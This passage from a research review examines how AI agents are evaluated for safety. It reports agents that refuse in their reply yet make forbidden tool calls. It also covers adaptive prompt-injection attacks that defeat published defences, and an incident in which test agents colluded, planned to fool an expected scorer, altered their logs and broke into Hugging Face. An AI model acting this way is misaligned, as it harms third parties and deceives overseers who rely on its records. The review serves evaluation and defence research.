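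Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1 percent of the tasks without any jailbreak. A high harm score therefore doesn't show that a model refuses less as an agent than in chat, since it may rarely refuse in chat either. To compare the two, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as chat requests. GPT-4o refused 72.7 percent of the chat requests and 50.0 percent of the matching agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5 and 88.6 percent. Both models refused less often as agents, but the drops were much smaller than the one BrowserART found for GPT-4o.

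All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results say little about how often current models fail.

### The GAP benchmark

Some agents tested in BrowserART apologised, said they could not help, and then clicked the button anyway. AgentHarm could not count such cases because it reported refusals and harm separately. If an agent refuses in 50 of 100 runs and does harm in 50, anywhere from 0 to 50 runs could include both.

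Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted the overlap directly. In February 2026 they tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven harmful scenarios and two legitimate ones. They worded each scenario two ways and ran each version three times under every combination of three sets of standing instructions and three levels of monitoring. Of the 17,496 runs, 17,420 gave usable data.

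A gap occurs when the agent refuses in its final reply, reveals no private data there, and has nevertheless made at least one forbidden tool call. In one example, an agent on a drug trial receives a jailbreak aimed at patient data. It queries the clinical database and exports a document, both with forbidden settings, and replies, "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols". The scoring works as follows:

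1. A program compares each tool call with the rules for that field. Both calls break the rules, so the action is unsafe.
2. It searches the final reply for phrases that signal refusal, and counts this reply as a refusal.
3. It searches the reply for personal details that the researchers planted in the data. It finds none, so the text is safe.
4. Safe text and an unsafe action together make a gap.

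A different reply would have changed the result:

| Forbidden tool call | Refusal in the final reply | Private data in the final reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Gap |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Leak |
| Yes | No | No | Unsafe action, but neither gap nor leak |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Safe action |

One set of standing instructions told the agent to check that every action was authorised and, if it could not comply, to explain why instead of calling tools. Cartagena and Teixeira still found 219 gaps under those instructions, in about 5 percent of the harmful scenarios. The gaps were spread across all six models, and 108 of them were in law.

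With the same safety instructions, agents made a forbidden call in more than a third of the harmful runs, and only about a seventh of those runs were gaps. In most of the others, the agent also revealed private data in its reply.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a request as a jailbreak and resolved not to comply, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys. It reasoned that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. They did, but other runs had no such controls. GPT-5.2 sometimes blanked out personal details in its reply but passed the real ones to a tool.

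### How much the instructions matter

The neutral instructions asked the agent to use its tools to help the user. The safety instructions added the warning described above, and the third set told the agent to call tools first and use them freely. The table gives the share of harmful runs in which the agent made no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Told to use tools freely | Range in points |
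|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

So a test with only one set of instructions could make GPT-5.2 look fairly safe or very unsafe. Its written refusals also often didn't match its actions. When told to use tools freely, it refused in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79 percent. Claude did this in 7 percent of the runs where it refused.

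Unlike the other models in the table, DeepSeek made fewer tool calls when told to make more. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this.

They also attribute much of Claude's lead to its avoiding tools. With neutral instructions, it called no tool in 74 percent of the harmful runs. When it did call one, it was safe only 24 percent of the time, not far above the other models' 11 to 15 percent. But this comparison seems unfair to Claude. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counts as forbidden, so declining to call the tool is usually the right response. A better check would be whether Claude still completes legitimate tasks, which would show that it is telling harmful requests from harmless ones and not just avoiding tools.

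### What a gap score can hide

A model that never refuses has a gap score of zero, however many forbidden calls it makes. Claude, when given safety instructions, and DeepSeek, when told to use tools freely, both had gaps in about 1 percent of harmful runs, but Claude made a forbidden call in 5 percent of those runs and DeepSeek in 50 percent. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore treat the rate of forbidden calls as the main measure of safety.

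The timing is also ambiguous, because tool calls come before the final reply. An agent might fetch the records and only then decline to pass them on because of what they contain. The benchmark counts this as a gap, which is reasonable where the query itself is a breach, but it's a different failure from refusing and acting anyway.

The simulated tools required no login and returned all their data to anyone who asked, so the results show what agents attempt, not what a real hospital's software would allow. Phrase matching has the same weaknesses here as in chat, but its errors were mostly missed refusals rather than false ones. An LLM judge agreed with it 97.1 percent of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements the judge identified a refusal that phrase matching had missed, so the true number of gaps is probably a little higher. The rules also flagged 3.8 percent of the legitimate runs,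 and 14.2 percent of DeepSeek's, so they overstate the danger somewhat.

### Studies from autumn 2026

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models each request both as plain chat and with tools available. They analyzed only the requests that a model had refused in chat, which avoided the problem of models that never refuse. With tools available, the models made unsafe tool calls on 10 to 52 percent of these requests. A chat refusal rate is a poor guide to how a model will act. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost the same share of harmful chat requests (75 and 76 percent), but Qwen3-14B made unsafe tool calls on 52 percent of the requests it had refused, and Llama on 23 percent.

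Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven smaller open models a single tool that fetches a web page. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also refused in writing 33.6 percent of the time. Mistral-7B failed in the opposite way. It called the tool for only 7.8 percent of the harmful requests, so it would have ranked as the safest of the seven on tool calls alone. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2 percent of its answers were harmful.

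Refusals can also fail partway through a task. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose earlier conversation contained a jailbreak or a harmless substitute for one. They paused each agent just before a possible unauthorised action, then resumed it twice from that point, once with a neutral reminder and once with a reminder to check safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action both times in 85.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The low figure may mean that the newer model rarely took the action in the first place. The safety reminder also interfered with harmless tasks. Mistral-Small-24B finished 13.1 percent of them after the neutral reminder but not after the safety reminder.

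Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed jailbreak research and tested defences on two small models. They found that a defence can filter the final answer while the planning, memory and tool steps remain unsafe.

These studies confirm that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2024, but none measures how common it is in the strongest models of late 2026. The models tested in GAP come closest, but they are at least ten months old. The autumn studies mainly used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

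### Why refusals weaken

The simplest explanation is that agents are told to act. AgentHarm told its agents to call all necessary tools and ask no follow-up questions. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9 to 82.6 percent. Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from how people set up agents, not from what the models learned. The setup doesn't explain all of it, since gaps and forbidden calls persisted under safety instructions.

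A second explanation is that developers took their refusal examples from chat. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model produces text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly reaches the text. Their own results count against a strong version of this, because a few sentences of safety instructions raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe actions from 31 to 73 percent. Nawal and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training their seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers, none containing tool calls. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 94.9 percent of the harmless calls. The other four lost too much of their ordinary tool use for a fair comparison, and the researchers trained each model only once. Still, the results show that refusals learned in text can carry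 over to actions.

Researchers could measure how much training on chat examples contributes to the failure to refuse in agents by training three copies of one model on the same requests. One copy would learn from written refusals, another from declined tool calls, and a third from both, with equal numbers of examples. If the second copy refused far more often as an agent than the first, the training data would be the likely cause.

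Gupta and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented 13 to 34 percent of unsafe tool calls in four models and 90 percent in the fifth. This worked mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool, so the pattern seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

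Long contexts may also weaken refusals, because a browser agent reads whole web pages and a record of its own actions. When Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page before each chat request, only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Length also can't explain the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose models made unsafe calls with no earlier steps to read. But an encyclopedia article differs from a history of actions, so a fairer test would keep the request and the tools fixed and compare irrelevant text, harmless past actions and harmful past actions of equal length.

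Agents may also carry out a harmful task because it is split into steps that each look harmless. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study called STAC, in which harmless-looking tool calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90 percent of the time. The GAP rules check one call at a time and would miss many of these sequences. But splitting cannot explain most of the gaps the benchmark did find, because 167 of the 219 involved a single forbidden call. Researchers could isolate the effect of splitting by giving an agent the same task whole and in pieces, with the same tools.

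In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of this vulnerability by building an agent around GPT-4o one part at a time. They tested every version on ten harmful requests, running each request three times.

| Version | Runs with a clear refusal, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a chatbot | 30 |
| User's goal also placed in the standing instructions | 28 |
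| Model also chooses its actions one step at a time | 22 |
| Model also sees web pages and its past actions (the full agent) | 16 |
| Full agent on real websites instead of imitations | 3 |

Fewer refusals do not always mean more harm. The full agent's reported 46.6 percent rate of following harmful commands counts every run without a refusal, but the agent completed the harmful task in only 33.3 percent of runs. On real websites, it refused far less often but completed the task in only 3.3 percent of runs, because the pages were harder to operate.

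The versions differ by only two to six runs for each part added, and the runs cover only ten requests. The parts also affect one another. Choosing actions step by step had no effect until the user's goal was in the standing instructions, so adding the parts in another order could have changed which ones appeared responsible.

The evidence on tools also conflicts. Kumar and colleagues found that giving chat models tools alone did not make them much less likely to refuse, while Gupta and colleagues found many unsafe calls with little more than tools added. The two studies tested different models, but Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording, naming specific tools in the requests that came with tools but not in the chat versions. Running the same requests with and without tools, and with and without the tools' names, would show which change matters.

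## Prompt injection defences that passed fixed tests

In prompt injection, the user has asked for nothing harmful, so refusing harmful requests does not help. The agent has to notice that an instruction came from an email, web page or file rather than its user. Since 2024, many developers have reported defences that cut the attack success rate to almost zero, often on the AgentDojo benchmark and often against the same few planted messages. When researchers wrote new messages for the same tasks, most of these defences failed.

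### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each test case has four parts:

1. The user task. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file.
2. The planted instruction. The benchmark inserts the attacker's message into something the agent has to read, such as the bill. The attacker's goal might be to get as much money as possible sent to their own account.
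3. The simulated software. The agent makes tool calls that read and change stored records of payments, emails or bookings. Nothing leaves the simulation.
4. The final state. When the agent stops, one program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal came about, for instance whether the records now show a payment to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues avoided LLM judges because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

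The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The office setting has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases. Slack adds 105 (21 × 5), travel 140 (20 × 7) and banking 144 (16 × 9), for a total of 629. The collection has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

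AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks that the agent completes with and without an attack, and the attack success rate. The completion rates are necessary because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

The main attack in the original study was a single message template. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 percent of cases when it used the correct names of the user and the model. A similar version that addressed the user by the wrong name succeeded in 23.2 percent. The best defence had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside data, which lowered the attack's success rate to 7.5 percent. An agent that has picked only a tool for reading email cannot be tricked into sending any. But in 17 percent of the cases, the tools the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack.

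Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add their own attacks. They warned against treating the attacks that came with it as a fixed test, because it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one attack. Many developers tested their defences only on those attacks.

### New attacks on the same tasks

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which shows what a fixed set of attacks can miss. It covers tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held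 back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

Both tests used the same model, so the 70-point difference came from the attack. The new attack also worked on tasks the testers had held back while developing it, and it carried over to the other three settings.

The institute also looked separately at five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but the rates for individual goals varied widely. Because the goals also differed in how much damage they would do, a low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high rate on the harmless email.

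When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every try had an independent 57 percent chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries. The rate rose because some attacks had failed the first time by chance, but it stopped at 80 percent because others failed nearly every time.

If an attacker's tries are independent and each has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But if an attack always works on 2 percent of users and never on the rest, trying it 100 times on one user still has only a 2 percent chance of success. An attacker who emails 10,000 people once each would succeed against about 200 of their agents in either case.

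### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The defences belong to four families:

- Prompting defences change the text around the task. Spotlighting marks outside text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
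- Training defences teach the model from examples of attacks. These are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks. These are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of attack. MELON is the other.

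Each automated attack repeatedly proposes candidate messages, scores them, and uses the best to write more. For AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search in which one language model rewrites earlier messages and another rates the results from 1 to 10. They ran it on 80 cases from the office, Slack and travel settings, with up to 800 queries to the defended agent per case. The table compares the search's success rates with those of AgentDojo's own fixed message.

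| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed message | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
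| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would have measured a perfect score whatever the defence did. The undefended model was still vulnerable to the search, which succeeded in 75 percent of cases.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent. The attacks did not need enormous resources. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the table, counting only successful searches.

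MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but a search-based attack raised it to 96 percent. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past RPO 98 percent of the time and past Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. Against Data Sentinel, the same kind of attacker made the model perform a different task from the one it had been given, with more than 80 percent accuracy.

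The defence MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the returned text, so MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and 95 percent of the time when it knew how MELON worked.

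The figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different families of defence with different benchmarks and attacks. They checked the successful attacks by hand, since automated attackers can learn to exploit a scoring rule. They left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before the agent reads outside data, because planted text cannot change that plan in most of the researchers' test cases.

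### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges were based on AgentDojo tasks and used several models and defences. Participants typed a message, watched the agent respond and tried again. They beat every challenge, making 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

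People and the search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The search beat 69 percent of them and people beat 100 percent, but a scenario counted as beaten by people if any participant beat it. Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search had one run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them beat 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search, so one run of the search was about as good as a strong individual. A fairer test would give the search many independent runs, which Nasr and colleagues expect would improve its results considerably.

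The competition also shows why success rates per submission are hard to interpret. On one Slack task, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8 percent succeeded with PromptGuard in place. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have entered the two challenges, or the same people may have applied what they learned on the first to the second.

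### AutoDojo's cheaper adaptive attack

Few developers can organise a competition, and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues took expert work that others cannot easily repeat. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new attacks for whatever defence a developer wants to test. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attack messages, suggests why they failed and writes another. The program then plants the new message and counts how many user tasks it hijacks. It runs this cycle only six times per attacker goal. The program has no access to the target model's weights and is not told which defence is running, and each message has to work for several different user requests.

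With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0 percent with the fixed message to 28.0 percent against PIGuard, from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against DataFilter, and from 7.2 to 15.4 percent against Protect AI. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard was only 4.6 percent.

That last figure is lower than the 71 percent Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap may come from the different models and cases used in the two studies. But six rounds are far fewer than 800 queries, and a more persistent attacker could succeed more often than a low AutoDojo score suggests. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed message, partly because its messages have to differ from the ones it starts with. Developers should therefore test with both AutoDojo and the fixed message and report the higher success rate.

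Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each one left to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. Others, such as paying a bill, specify the action but leave the details to a file. The vaguest tell the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3 percent of the fully specified cases and 54.2 percent of the vaguest ones. An attacker's entry on a to-do list can look like ordinary data, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands may miss it.

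An average over all tasks therefore depends on how vague the benchmark's requests are. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, without trying to recognise attacks, stayed at or below 11 percent in every group.

### Defences that block useful work

A defence can also pass a fixed test because the test's tasks are too simple. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. AgentDojo's data also contains few instructions that an agent should follow, so a defence can ignore all outside instructions and still score almost as well. Real websites contain many useful instructions, for example when a checkout page tells the customer to log in first.

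AgentDyn has 60 user tasks about shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, which make 560 cases when combined with the attackers' goals. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The attackers' messages are in places an outsider could plausibly reach, such as an advertisement on a web page. In one AgentDojo case, by contrast, the attacker's message is in the main text of a harmless person's website.

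The table gives results for GPT-4o, except that MetaSecAlign is a model in its own right.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
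| MetaSecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

On AgentDyn, Protect AI and PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but they also kept the agent from doing almost any of its work because they could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Choosing tools in advance had been the best defence in the original AgentDojo study, but on AgentDyn it often excluded a tool that the agent later needed. CaMeL completed no tasks. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but when there was one, it discarded the whole web page or email along with the planted message.

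MetaSecAlign has the best balance in the table. The fixed message succeeded against it 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0 percent on AgentDyn, both far below the 96 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached with their search.

AgentDyn is better evidence about usefulness than about security, because it relies on AgentDojo's fixed message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are weak against the newest models. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed. The results therefore apply to agents that work unattended. A user who approves each purchase might catch some of these attacks and let some of the blocked tasks go ahead.

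### The 2026 public competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a larger competition with the British and American government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempted attacks against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and an LLM judge checked the reply.

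Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results, or 35 percent.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so a longer competition would probably have produced more. Dziemian and colleagues nonetheless call the rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely know so much. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because an attacker more skilled than the participants could do better with the same information.

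Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks that beat weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is, because the test contains few of the attacks that could beat the strong model.

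The competition is an imperfect way to rank the models. A few skilled people contributed many of the attacks, and participants could move freely between models, whose names they could not see. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks on a Kimi model, 35 percent succeeded without reasoning and 30 percent with it.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that tests like this must keep changing because attackers do. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, followed by a three-week public contest that pays for successful attacks on agents already in commercial use.

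### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve many of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call instead, and other detectors scan incoming text for planted instructions. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, it published the results of a prompt injection test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparable mode of OpenAI's own coding agent, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded.

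Zero successes do not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, this is about 0.4 percent, assuming that the ten runs of each scenario are independent. If all ten always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4 percent. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, since repeated tries did change some results in the US AI Safety Institute's test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate corresponds to 42 successes, and knowing how many scenarios they came from would help show how strongly runs of the same scenario are correlated.

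Both bounds also assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter. The test provides no evidence about other kinds of attacks, however many times the testers repeat each scenario.

Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have tuned auto mode to them. But the attacks were not adaptive. The testers optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among the results. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks developed against more vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones, so the newer Claude models might have done well here even if they have weaknesses of their own.

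The test also shows little about how much auto mode adds, because the newest Claude models almost never failed without it. Their failure rate was 0.09 percent, which would be about 2 failures in 2,160 attempts across three models.

In one of Anthropic's other tests, its classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same kind of command in an approval prompt caught 13.6 percent. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 7 percent of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. These figures show that the classifier makes mistakes, but they don't contradict the zero result, because they measure the classifier on its own, after the agent has already proposed something harmful.

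In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. Later that month, Johann Rehberger succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of attempts with an approach outside the tested set, though he made only five attempts at each of three variants (The Next Web, *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*). In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection. Rehberger's success therefore does not overturn the 0 in 720 result, which covers only the 72 scenarios tested, and it is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on real users.

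### Newer models and the value of filters

Developers can reply, with good evidence, that newer models are much harder to attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks for *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. They also note that the more capable Claude models in the competition were more robust. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found the opposite across the models they tested. Weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it, while stronger ones carried it out competently.

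Some of the improvement may come only from familiarity with old attacks. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained many newer models on widely used templates, including AgentDojo's. That would explain how GPT-5 Mini could resist the fixed message every time and still fail against the search in three cases out of four. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the search also needed more queries to find its first success, a median of 58 against GPT-5 Mini compared with 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both without a defence.

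Nasr and colleagues defeated all four filters they tested, but they still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. A fixed test is a reasonable way to measure protection against such attackers, for example somebody who copies a known attack message and sends it to thousands of inboxes. A filter also has to let ordinary work through, which Protect AI and PIGuard often failed to do. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

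## Agents that recognised or affected their own tests

An image classifier cannot find out that it is being tested, and its answer to one picture does not affect its next one. The people who built the earlier tools relied on both facts without having to say so. An agent that can run commands and read files may be able to study how a test is scored, alter the record of what it did, or get help from another run of the same test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test did all of these things, and broke into another company's systems in the process.

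### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets a target program and has to use one specified flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure its models' full ability. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet, run each one separately, and score them by a method they could not inspect.

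METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had six days at OpenAI's offices and access to about 1,300 transcripts. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

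The agents that joined the message board usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks for an ability it had not shown. Because of their mistaken belief, hundreds of agents searched for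 ways to fool the scorer they expected. The belief may also have kept some false successes out of the results, although METR did not look closely at what the agents finally submitted.

OpenAI describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already calculate the flags.

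Some agents also tampered with their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had made one tool call look like another. These were all small and obvious trials, but METR expects it missed some. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received. Benchmarks such as AgentHarm and GAP also need reliable records, because they score an agent largely from its recorded tool calls.

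A failed run was not always evidence of inability either. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured them to take part.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day. OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It now says that closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted it more than a day before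 the break-in.

The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of them, and about 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR caught several errors in the reading agents' analysis and could not rule out that those agents had misled it. This weakens METR's account of why the agents in the incident acted as they did more than its count of messages, which it took from a copy of the board. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

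### Why 1,200 runs may count as ten

Testers repeat a test because an average of many results is more reliable than one result. This works best when the runs are independent. If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, the average of n runs is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of runs falls from n when ρ is 0 to one when ρ is 1. For 1,200 runs with ρ = 0.1, it is 1,200 / 120.9, or about ten. The value 0.1 is an illustration, not an estimate for ExploitGym.

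If half the runs succeed, 1,200 independent runs would give the success rate to within about 3 percentage points, while ten would give it only to within about 31. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the effective number of runs can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, even 2,400 runs count as about ten independent ones.

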